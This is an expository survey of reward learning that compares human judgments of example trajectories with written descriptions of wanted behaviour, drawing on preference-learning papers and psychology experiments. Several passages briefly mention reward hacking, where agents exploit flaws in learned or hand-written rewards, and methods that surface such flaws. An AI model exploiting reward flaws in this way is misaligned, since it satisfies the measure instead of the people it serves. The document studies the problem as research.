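# Learning what people want from an agent: judging example trajectories or describing behaviour

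## The claim and the methods it compares

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers a goal from human feedback instead of having someone program it. People can give that feedback by judging recorded behaviour or by describing the behaviour they want in words, rules or numbers. A common claim in the field is that judging is more reliable, because people imagine behaviour poorly and cannot state their own trade-offs. Testing this claim requires specifying which methods it compares and what "reliable" means.

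*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has to find an object at midnight without disturbing a child who has just fallen asleep. Suppose the object is the owner's glasses. The owner can tell the robot to find them quietly, or can watch two recorded runs and pick one. In the first run, the robot reaches the glasses fast but bumps a chair. The owner picks the second, in which the robot goes slowly, covers more of the house and touches nothing.

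Both answers express the same wish incompletely. The instruction doesn't indicate how long the owner would wait for silence. The choice shows that, in one pair of runs, the owner thought avoiding the bump was worth the delay, but not whether the reason was dislike of the noise or worry about the chair.

### Terms

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of what the agent did and what happened in one run. A person might see it as a video, a path on a map or a transcript. A reward function scores each step, and training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour behaviour with a high total score. When a reward function adds up several measurable aspects of behaviour, each aspect has a feature weight that sets how much it counts. For the midnight search, Hwang and colleagues suggest weights of 0 on time efficiency, 0.3 on exploring the house and 0.7 on safety, which here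 mostly means not hitting things. For a user in a hurry, they put all the weight on time efficiency.

To see how the weights work, suppose the quick run earns 4 for time, 2 for exploration and 1 for safety, and the careful run earns 3, 5 and 4. Under the midnight weights, the quick run totals 1.3 and the careful run 4.3. Under the weights of the user in a hurry, the totals are 4 and 3, so the quick run scores higher. Learning what this owner wants therefore means finding three weights, if three weights can capture it. Hwang and colleagues assume that they can, and that the weights stay constant over time.

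An example judgment is any feedback a person gives on behaviour they are shown. A description is any statement of wanted behaviour that a person makes without judging an instance of it. A description complete enough for a system to act on is a specification. "Be quiet" is not complete enough, but the three weights are, because Hwang and colleagues trained a policy that takes the weights as an input and changes its behaviour to match without retraining.

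### Ways of judging and ways of describing

The best-known example judgment is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In a rating, the person scores a single trajectory. In a correction, the person intervenes to change the behaviour, for instance by pushing the robot's arm away from a vase. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat such a push as a choice from all the pushes available, so the path it produces should be better than the paths the others would have produced. They apply the same reasoning to simple reward and punishment, citing studies showing that people grade a robot against their own expectations, so a mediocre run can earn praise from an owner who expected worse.

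Descriptions include instructions, rules (such as "never enter the nursery"), sets of feature weights, reward code and answers to general questions. An example of a general question is "Would you rather wait five more minutes or hear one bump?" It asks for a comparison, but the owner has seen no behaviour, so the answer is a description.

Words must be translated before a robot can act on them, and the translation can introduce errors of its own. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", an instruction a robot can satisfy by never moving. Their remedy is to consider what else the person might have said. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have asked for that. Reward code looks more exact, but they treat it with similar caution. They take it as evidence about the goal in the situations its designer had in mind, which may fail elsewhere. Such code is usually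 called a proxy reward, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes it as feedback with descriptive intent, given about features of behaviour.

Some methods have features of both approaches. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used comparative comments in words to improve robot trajectories. Such a comment is still an example judgment, because it is about a run the person has just watched. Other methods use one approach and then the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward function and repairs it with preferences between trajectories, though its experiments used simulated preferences rather than people's.

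Demonstrations need separate treatment because the person has to produce the example, for instance by steering the robot through the dark house with a joystick, and that takes a skill that judging does not. Many people who would crash the robot could still say which of two recordings was quieter. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives this difficulty as its reason for asking people for preferences or rankings. But someone who steers badly may still describe well, so a failed demonstration is not evidence that a description would also have failed.

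### From a choice to a reward function

To learn from a comparison, a system needs some account of how a person's choices depend on what the person values. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If trajectory A has total value V(A) and trajectory B has V(B), then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. In the invented scores above, the careful run scores 3 higher under the midnight weights, so the model predicts that the owner picks it 95% of the time. For the user in a hurry, the quick run scores 1 higher, so the model predicts that this user picks it 73% of the time.

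To learn from many recorded choices, the system uses the formula to search for the reward function under which those choices would have been most probable. A single choice, such as the midnight one, barely narrows the plausible values of the three weights, but a few dozen choices between well-varied runs narrow them a lot. Some systems synthesise trajectories for that purpose.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes mostly when the options are close. Jeon and colleagues include a coefficient for how rational the person is, and doubling it raises the 73% to 88%. Even so, the predicted error rate approaches zero as the difference grows. But people sometimes click the wrong button even when the difference is large, so some researchers assume that 10% of answers are random. The prediction for a difference of 3 then falls from 95% to 91%, and no prediction exceeds 95%, however large the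 difference.

### The 2017 paper

The random-answer correction comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which gave the claim its modern form. Researchers had already trained agents on human rankings for years, mostly in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to neural networks, simulated robots and Atari games. In their system, the agent acted, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a network fitted a reward function to the comparisons. The agent then tried to maximise that reward function, and the cycle repeated. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought agents close to the level they reached when trained on the true reward, but the Atari results were less consistent.

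In the best-known example, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. The function multiplied backward rotation by a bonus for height and a couple of other terms. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant. This is thin evidence for comparing the methods, because it covers one task and one attempt at code, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback and judged the elegance.

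Christiano and colleagues wrote that demonstration fails where people can recognise a behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. They also argued that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it. They preferred comparisons to absolute scores because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons. That remark is the closest the paper comes to the reliability claim, but it compares two ways of judging examples and does not address descriptions. It also rests on the team's working experience, not on a measured rate of consistency.

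The experiments also relied on descriptions, because the contractors who judged the benchmark tasks worked from written instructions. For Hopper, they were to prefer whichever clip moved the robot's centre further to the right, and to break ties by height. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they were to put standing upright first. On that task, human feedback clearly outperformed comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, apparently because of that instruction. The contractors thus turned a goal already described in words into a form that a learning system of 2017 could use. The paper's main contrast was with goals written as code. Ordinary language became a practical alternative later. By 2023, Hwang and colleagues could use ChatGPT to turn an owner's instruction into feature weights.

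Comparisons became widespread anyway. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people now often take "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean reinforcement learning from human preferences. Language model developers adopted the method, and preference data still plays a central part in the models' safety training, personalisation and evaluation, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

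### What "more reliable" can mean

The word can mean at least four things: that a person gives the same answer when asked again, that different people agree, that the learned preferences predict held-out choices (those the researchers kept out of the learning data), or that the trained policy is better.

Repetition is the easiest to check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language-model responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29. These samples are small, but the pattern fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which people answer less consistently when the options are close. Other cases do not fit the model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point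 scale. A greeting offers little to have a preference about, but the person had to enter a number anyway.

Perfectly stable answers can still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater will pass any repeat test, even if the people who commissioned the ratings meant something else. Unstable answers do not necessarily cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a system trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

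The 2017 preference for comparisons over scores has the most support in evidence that people agree more when they compare. When raters judged computer-generated gestures for *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), agreement reached 0.77 with pairwise comparisons and 0.62 with rating scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a smaller gap for aesthetic judgments of images, with 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings on a measure that corrects for chance. Agreement matters a good deal when the question has one right answer, but much less for the midnight robot, since one owner may want silence and another may want the glasses without either being mistaken.

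A test on held-out choices comes closer to what a personal robot needs, but it can favour learning from example judgments because the held-out choices are themselves example judgments. If an owner's snap choices between clips share some bias, a system trained on such choices will reproduce the bias and score well, while an accurate description of what the owner wants will score lower because it omits the bias.

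That leaves the trained policy, which is what the owner will use. Its quality depends on much besides the feedback. In the Atari game Qbert, the 2017 system never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge. Such a failure reflects the clip length at least as much as the idea of judging. The finished policy also has to be evaluated, and outside simulations with a known reward, people usually do this by watching more behaviour.

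A method can do better on one of these measures and worse on another within a single experiment. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 students rated 800 machine translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compared the same translations in pairs. Students who compared pairs were more consistent with their own earlier answers, scoring 0.51 against 0.40 for those who gave ratings, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between people was about equal, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings. But a reward model trained on the ratings tracked the quality of unseen translations better (a correlation of 0.22 against 0.13), and the translation system trained with it gained 1.1 points on BLEU,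 a standard score of overlap with reference translations, against 0.8 for the comparisons. Selecting the method with the higher repeat consistency would therefore have produced the slightly worse system. Comparisons lose some information that ratings keep, because a tie looks the same whether both translations are good or both are terrible. The study is small, and its test on unseen translations used reference texts, not human choices.

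### Effort

Effort is a separate consideration, and it can trade off against every kind of reliability. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours per task. Hwang and colleagues used from 2 comparisons between groups of trajectories to 500 comparisons between single trajectories, while the alternative took one instruction. Yang and colleagues found that comparative comments in words took 11.3% less time than plain preferences.

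More consistent answers often take more time. In *FARPLS* (2024), one group labelled robot trajectories with a baseline interface and another used an interface designed to draw attention to details of each run. The second group had a higher average consistency score, 0.89 against 0.79, but took significantly longer. Agreement between people also costs more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that judgments of audio reach moderate reliability with three or four raters per item, at roughly triple the cost of one, and good agreement at nine times the cost. Ratings can be cheaper than comparisons, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that they are poor at separating items of similar quality.

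The methods also differ in who does the work. An engineer spent two hours on the backflip code, which an ordinary owner could not have written. Almost anyone can spend an hour picking the better clip from each pair. Writing an instruction takes a few seconds, and the rest of the work falls to whoever built the system that interprets it.

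## What each kind of answer tells a learning system

An answer helps a learning system to the extent that it rules out reward functions the person might have had in mind. Clicking on the better of two clips rules out different reward functions than giving an instruction or writing a reward by hand. To compare these answers, the system needs a single model of how people choose them. Jeon and colleagues propose one called reward-rational choice.

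### Every answer as a choice

The model treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people tend to pick the option that best serves their goal. For each kind of feedback, whoever builds the system has to supply the set of options and a rule, called the grounding, that turns each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores only robot behaviour, so it can't score a sentence or a shove directly.

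| Feedback | What the person chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs on the screen | The run the person picked |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | The run so far, then standing still |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any run that complies, all equally likely |
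| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in the designer's test environments when it follows that reward |

The probability that a person chooses option c, given a reward function r, is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the average reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the coefficient for the person's rationality. When the only options are two runs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The system starts with a belief about how plausible each reward function is, multiplies each plausibility by the probability of the person's choice under that reward function, and rescales. If the answers are independent given the reward function, the system can combine a push, a sentence and ten comparisons by multiplying their probabilities.

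Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug to reach a goal. Three weights describe what the person wants, one each for being on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to one across it, the system can discard the half of the reward functions in which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more reward functions, because the person chose it over every other path, including those that never reach the goal. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

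One advantage of comparisons that doesn't depend on psychology is that the system knows what the options were. When the person gives an instruction, the builder has to guess what else they considered saying, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a bad model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

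### The price of a bump

Suppose an owner cares only about how long a robot's run lasts and how often the robot bumps into things, and considers each bump as bad as k extra seconds. The penalty for a run is then its length in seconds plus k times the number of bumps, and the system has to find k.

The owner first compares run A, which takes 40 seconds with no bumps, and run B, which takes 25 seconds with two. If each bump counts as k extra seconds, run A totals 40 and run B totals 25 + 2k. If the owner picks A, then 25 + 2k is more than 40, so k is more than 7.5. The owner then compares run C, which also takes 40 seconds with no bumps, and run D, which takes 10 seconds with two. If the owner picks D, then 10 + 2k is less than 40, so k is less than 15. Together, these two choices place k between 7.5 and 15 seconds.

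The owner could instead have said "a bump is as bad as 10 seconds", which gives k in one sentence if it is true. If the owner's figure might be off by a factor of two in either direction, k could be from 5 to 20, a range twice as wide as the one from the two choices.

The owner can also choose wrongly. Suppose k really is 10 and the owner picks the better run only 73% of the time when the costs differ by 5 seconds. Run A beats run B by 5 seconds and run D beats run C by 10, so under the formula the owner picks A 73% of the time and D 88% of the time. Both answers are right 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, a system that treated the answers as strict inequalities would rule out the true value. A system that used the probabilities would only shift its belief the wrong way, and would need more questions to recover.

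A question with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If the system initially treats every value of k from 0 to 30 seconds as equally likely, the answers above narrow k to a quarter of that range, which amounts to two bits. An answer from someone who is right only 73% of the time provides at most about 0.16 bits, so it takes about six such answers to match one perfect answer. An answer that gives a whole number from 1 to 60 provides 5.9 bits if every number is equally likely beforehand.

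In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) says an important limitation of comparisons is that each one provides little information. A demonstration shows an action at every time step, while a comparison gives only one verdict on two whole trajectories. Bıyık's remedies include choosing questions by how much information they are expected to provide and allowing richer answers, such as picking the best of several runs or ranking them all. Picking the best of four runs can provide up to two bits and ranking all four up to 4.6, both less than the owner's one sentence about bumps provides.

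The case for examples therefore has to rest on accuracy rather than on how much each answer conveys. It depends on people choosing correctly between runs more reliably than they state how much a bump matters to them.

### A written reward as evidence

A stated number can also be accurate in one place and wrong in another, so Jeon and colleagues treat reward code only as evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this idea in 2017 and called it inverse reward design.

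In the choice model, the designer picks the written reward from all those they might have written, and is more likely to pick one that leads to good behaviour, judged by their real goal, in the environments where they developed the reward. The robot infers which real goals would have made this choice likely and treats them all as possible.

Under this reading, an exact number for the bump penalty can tell the robot no more than a comparison of runs would. Suppose the designer wrote "10 seconds per bump" and tested the robot in a room where it could take only run A or run B. The robot took A, as the designer wanted, but it would also have taken A at 8 seconds per bump, or at 50. If the designer made no mistakes, the robot can conclude only that a bump counts for more than 7.5 seconds, which it would also have learned from one choice of A over B. If the designer also tested a room with runs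 C and D and was happy to see D, the range is again 7.5 to 15 seconds.

This reading is right if the number came from a designer who tried values until the robot behaved well, because those trials give good evidence for the range but none for 10 in particular. If an owner has thought about the trade-off and means 10, this reading discards some of the information the owner provided.

The caution is useful in unfamiliar rooms. Suppose the test rooms had no rugs, so the designer never wrote a term for them. A robot that takes the reward literally gives rugs a weight of zero and tracks mud across them. A robot using inverse reward design recognises that the designer would have written the same reward for the test rooms whether or not they cared about muddy rugs, so it can go around rugs to be safe.

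### Generating the examples

The robot could instead learn about rugs before it meets one, by showing the owner what crossing one would look like. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. They argue that in complex settings a user may not foresee everything an agent might do, and so can't write a reward function that covers it. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), has four steps.

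1. The system learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, without involving the user. The model predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. In the original experiments the recordings came mostly from agents acting at random.
2. The system uses the model to synthesise trajectories that would be informative to ask about.
3. The user labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe. The system trains a reward model on the labels, then goes back to step 2, until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
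4. The agent plans its actions with the environment model and the reward model, and starts work in the real environment.

"Hypothetical" in the title means that the agent never performed the behaviour. A model generated it and the user looked at it, so the user didn't have to imagine anything. ReQueST therefore collects example judgments as defined here, and its results provide no evidence about how well people can judge behaviour they have only heard or read about.

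The second step searches for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). The term J(τ) estimates how useful the user's labels would be, p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the environment model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours trajectories for which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards. The second favours high predicted reward, because if the reward model has a flaw, an agent would exploit it through such behaviour. The third favours low predicted reward, so that the user sees dangerous behaviour that would rarely turn up otherwise. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any the user has labelled.

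In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner nearest the trap during testing. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In two comparison systems, one of which used an approach adapted from Christiano and colleagues, the user gave feedback only on behaviour that had occurred in the training environment. These systems learned nothing about the trap, and their agents fell into it in 75% of test runs and never completed the task.

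Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward also exposed an error. The reward model was initially trained on a few demonstrations in which the good states were up and to the right, so it also predicted high reward further in that direction, past the goal. The system therefore synthesised trajectories that ended in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

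Reddy and colleagues set up the map so that agents would rarely come across the trap in training, which favours a method that can get feedback on places no agent has been. They did the same with handwritten digits, training on 5 to 9 and testing on 0 to 4. When they tested in the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other systems on either task, and sometimes worse. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST beat the other systems, mostly because they rarely showed the user a car leaving the road.

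A larger limitation is that every user was a computer program that looked up the correct label. The program could label even images that would confuse a person. The map task needed λ = 0, which puts no weight on realism, and Reddy and colleagues note that this setting can produce trajectories a user can't understand. Their experiments therefore show which examples are worth labelling if the labels are always correct.

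Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional arena and had to eat up to three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn a model of it. Judging 700 clips took only ten hours. The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard agent, even counting the contractors' own falls while exploring.

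The contractors gave much more than one bit per clip. They drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, on a scale from −1 to 1, which took about 90 seconds for 50 frames. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the labels good, neutral and unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so only those could be labelled "good". A curve is informative in almost every clip because it can rise as the agent nears an apple.

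But the curves also depended a good deal on descriptions. Rahtz and colleagues had told the contractors to base them on the distance to the nearest visible apple, and to make them negative near the edge. Followed exactly, that rule rewards an agent for walking up to an apple and standing there, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating it. The 2017 contractors had also worked from written instructions. Rahtz and colleagues defend learning from the curves by arguing that distance to an apple is hard to compute from pixels. That is a reason to have people look at the clips, but it doesn't show that the contractors couldn't have described what they wanted.

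### Priorities that span many decisions

All these methods collect answers about one run, or one moment, at a time, but some of what people want depends on the pattern across many decisions. Someone allocating kidneys or food aid, for example, may want each group to get its fair share, and no single allocation is fair or unfair in that sense. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, work out what one can learn about such wishes from comparisons.

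In Flanigan and Si's model, a decision rule fixes an outcome for every possible case. A person has several weighted priorities, each of which gives a score to whole rules. In a local comparison, the person chooses which of two outcomes the rule should give in one case. To answer according to one priority, they have to compare two rules that differ only in that case. For some priorities, such as "save as many people as possible", the difference in score is the same whatever happens in the other cases. Flanigan and Si call these priorities separable. For others, such as equality or proportional shares, the answer can change depending on the outcomes in the other cases.

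Their simplest example has two goods and two recipients, one a relative of the person answering and the other a stranger. Equality scores 1 if each gets one good and 0 if either gets both. The person is asked who should get the first good, without being told who will get the second. Equality favours the relative if the second good is going to the stranger, and the stranger if it is going to the relative, so these two effects cancel. A priority for family favours the relative either way. The answers will therefore reflect family alone, even if the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. A system that learns from them gives both goods to the relative, which scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, while an even split scores 0.95.

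Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels exactly in every question, no number of local comparisons can reveal its weight. People who hold the priority and people who don't will give the same answers, apart from the level of noise, so a better learning algorithm doesn't help.

Many priorities of this sort don't cancel exactly, and a standard algorithm can then misinterpret what is left. Suppose the person wants the first recipient to get 55% of the goods and the second 45%. With two goods, an even split comes closest. But leaving the first recipient with nothing is slightly worse than leaving the second with nothing, so on balance the person favours the first recipient in each question. An algorithm that fits the Bradley-Terry model infers that the first recipient should get everything. Flanigan and Si think that such priorities may be recoverable if the algorithm is told what kind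 of priority to look for. They suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first and using those statements to interpret the comparisons, but they have not yet fully worked out the method.

The proof assumes that when a question leaves out the other cases, people treat all the possible rules for those cases alike. A real person might instead assume that the stranger usually loses out, and a preference for equality would then show up in their answers. The researcher could also fill the gap by showing two complete records of who got what, so that the person judges the pattern itself. The result therefore applies to comparisons that isolate a case, as most comparisons between robot trajectories do. An owner who wants a robot to divide its night-time noise evenly between two bedrooms can say so in a sentence, but can't express it by choosing between clips of a single night, however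 accurately they choose.

### Forced answers and "undecided"

A person's priorities can also conflict within one case. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. Most comparison interfaces require people to answer even when their priorities conflict.

For each question, Flanigan and Si's model totals the evidence in favour of each option. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the totals. Totals of 0.45 and 0.40 differ by 0.05, as do totals of 0.06 and 0.01, so Bradley-Terry predicts the same nearly even odds whether the person is in conflict or indifferent. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry and its relatives are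 the special case of their model in which every priority is separable and people are never undecided.

People seem to hesitate when they compare options. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

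To see what forcing an answer does, they simulated people choosing among candidates described by five features, with 40 sets of true weights. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some went by their most important feature that favoured either candidate, and some chose the candidate most like themselves. The learning algorithm treated every answer as a real preference. Its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those estimates were still good on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst case they lost 17% with the most-important-feature habit, 21% with coin flips and 39% when people favoured candidates like themselves. The distortion hardly matters for a system that makes many low-stakes choices, but it could matter a lot in allocating kidneys.

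Allowing people to answer "undecided" avoided this damage and also made learning more accurate. At a moderate level of indecision, an algorithm that used these answers got the total error in its weights below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for an algorithm limited to forced choices, even though the simulated people making those choices resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Dropping the undecided answers led to an error of 0.34. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict added almost nothing to a plain "undecided". Forced choices gave better results only at the most extreme level of indecision.

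The bump example shows why an undecided answer can be so informative. Suppose the owner counts each bump as k extra seconds and says "undecided" whenever two runs' totals differ by less than 2 seconds. The system shows a run of 40 seconds with no bumps and a run of 20 seconds with two, and the owner can't decide. Then 20 + 2k is within 2 seconds of 40, so k is between 9 and 11, which is a narrower range than the two decisive choices gave together.

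These gains come entirely from simulation, under favourable assumptions. Every priority was separable, and the algorithm was given the features that mattered in advance. It was also given how close a call had to be before a person became undecided, although it performed almost as well when it had to learn this along the way. The most important assumption was that the simulated people reported indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might click "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, in which case the answer would no longer indicate a close call. They add that the benefit may be smaller when the algorithm doesn't choose the questions, since questions picked at random may produce fewer undecided answers, or less informative ones.

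## Laboratory evidence on imagining and explaining preferences

The case for judging examples depends on people choosing more accurately than they describe. To describe how a robot should search a dark house, someone has to keep several considerations in mind, picture how a run would go, know how much each consideration matters to them, and already have a preference to report. Psychologists have studied each of these abilities, mostly outside robotics. Their results support some parts of the claim much better than others, and one well-replicated finding favours description.

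### Keeping several things in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold ready for use at one time. In 1956, George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, such as a familiar word. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviewed a wide variety of data suggesting that the limit is only three to five chunks. One explanation Cowan offers is that the focus of attention has a fixed capacity, while other temporary storage fades with time. Some researchers doubt that short-term memory needs its own theory.

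A working-memory limit of three to five chunks doesn't favour either method in general. The owner can state the three weights in the midnight example within that limit. Weighing nine aspects of a run at once could exceed it, but the owner can write a description down, reread it and revise it, which removes most of the demand on memory. Judging also uses working memory, because a person who watches two clips in turn has to remember the first while watching the second.

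Imagination seems to have tighter limits. A researcher writing in Undark describes experiments that measured priming, the influence of an imagined picture on what a person sees next. Priming fell to chance when people had to imagine about three or four items at once. People also rated their images as less vivid when they had more to imagine, and the images were already less precise with more than one.

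Those pictures were still, whereas a robot's run involves movement. *The capacity limits of mental simulation* reports nine experiments in which 313 people watched animated objects and continued the motion in their minds up to a set point. With one object, their estimates matched what would really have happened. With two, they couldn't track both at once, although people can follow a handful of moving objects by sight, according to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). The published version, *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), concludes that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. The result held when objects passed behind something in a natural way and when the physics was very simple, and control experiments ruled out noise and lack of motivation as explanations.

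This is good evidence for part of the claim. An owner who tries to picture the robot coming down the hall while the cat runs across it will probably have to imagine one moving and then the other, whereas a recording shows both moving at once. The recording loses this advantage if what the owner wants doesn't depend on how the movements interact. For example, "Don't wake the child" describes an outcome, which the owner can want without picturing any path through the house.

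### Thinking through a plan

An owner could also try to improve a description by thinking harder about what might happen. Yang and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, tested whether this kind of thinking teaches people anything about an environment. Participants guided an agent across a grid of 24 tiles. Some tiles were always safe, and the others turned to quicksand 80% of the time. Participants planned a whole route, then watched the agent walk it and saw which tiles on the route were quicksand that day. They did this 15 times on each grid, with new starting points, goals and road blocks each time.

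In a pilot study with 60 people, one group only watched runs. A second group also planned an imaginary route after each run, from a different starting point on a new day. A third looked back at the run they had just watched and planned a better one. Neither of these two groups received feedback on their imaginary routes. The third group was no better than the other two at avoiding unsafe tiles on later runs.

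Yang and Gerstenberg then tested people's knowledge directly by asking 98 of them to mark every tile on the grid as safe or unsafe after the runs. Those who had planned alternatives got an estimated 0.24 more tiles right, with a plausible range from 1.01 fewer to 1.48 more. The data are therefore consistent with a gain of up to about 6% of the grid, but not with a large one.

People took the exercise seriously, since their revised routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than the routes the agent had walked. In the pilot, the revised routes also contained fewer unsafe tiles than the routes people imagined for a new day, which crossed an estimated 3.33, compared with 3.49 for an ideal planner that knew nothing about the grid. This fits the idea that people are better at correcting a run in front of them than at planning for a situation they have to imagine. However, revising was easier because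 the tiles revealed by the last run stayed visible, which gave people some of the answers.

The experiment suggests that people describing behaviour are unlikely to learn the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to the agent, just by thinking about them. For example, an owner who doesn't know that the robot clips chairs when it turns probably won't find out that way. The experiment doesn't show that owners are unsure what they want, because everyone in it had the same goal and knew what it was. Imagining may also have been of little use in this task because, as Yang and Gerstenberg point out, people could do better simply by avoiding tiles where they had already seen quicksand. They also suggest that the effort of imagining may have cancelled its benefits, that people who only watched may have considered alternatives anyway, and that practising with an inaccurate mental model may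 add errors.

People may also overestimate how well a plan would go when they imagine it. In *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), people made sequences of decisions, and imagining a path could lead them to pursue it even when another was better. The effect was related to how much reward they expected along the imagined path. A learning model that added a bonus to imagined rewards could reproduce it. For example, if the imagined path is worth 4 and the alternative 5, a bonus of 2 makes the worse path seem worth 6. Feedback greatly weakened the effect, which is a reason to show people real outcomes before relying on what they say about a plan.

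People also tend to simulate actions they already consider good. Icard, Cushman and Knobe investigated why this bias might exist by running computer experiments with five agents that differed only in how they simulated actions. Simulating actions that already looked good generally helped the agents make better decisions later, although the advantage depended on the environment.

That habit suits someone deciding what to do next, since they gain little from rehearsing plans they would never carry out. It suits writing a reward function less well, because a designer who mostly pictures good runs won't write penalties for bad ones. ReQueST counteracts this habit by searching for trajectories with low predicted reward.

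### Preferences that form during the question

So far, the owner has had a definite preference but difficulty applying it. Sometimes the owner may have no settled preference. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it in response to a question instead of recalling it, an idea Paul Slovic set out in 1995. An owner who has never lived with a robot may not have decided how to trade minutes against bumps until someone asks, and the answer may then depend on how the question is asked.

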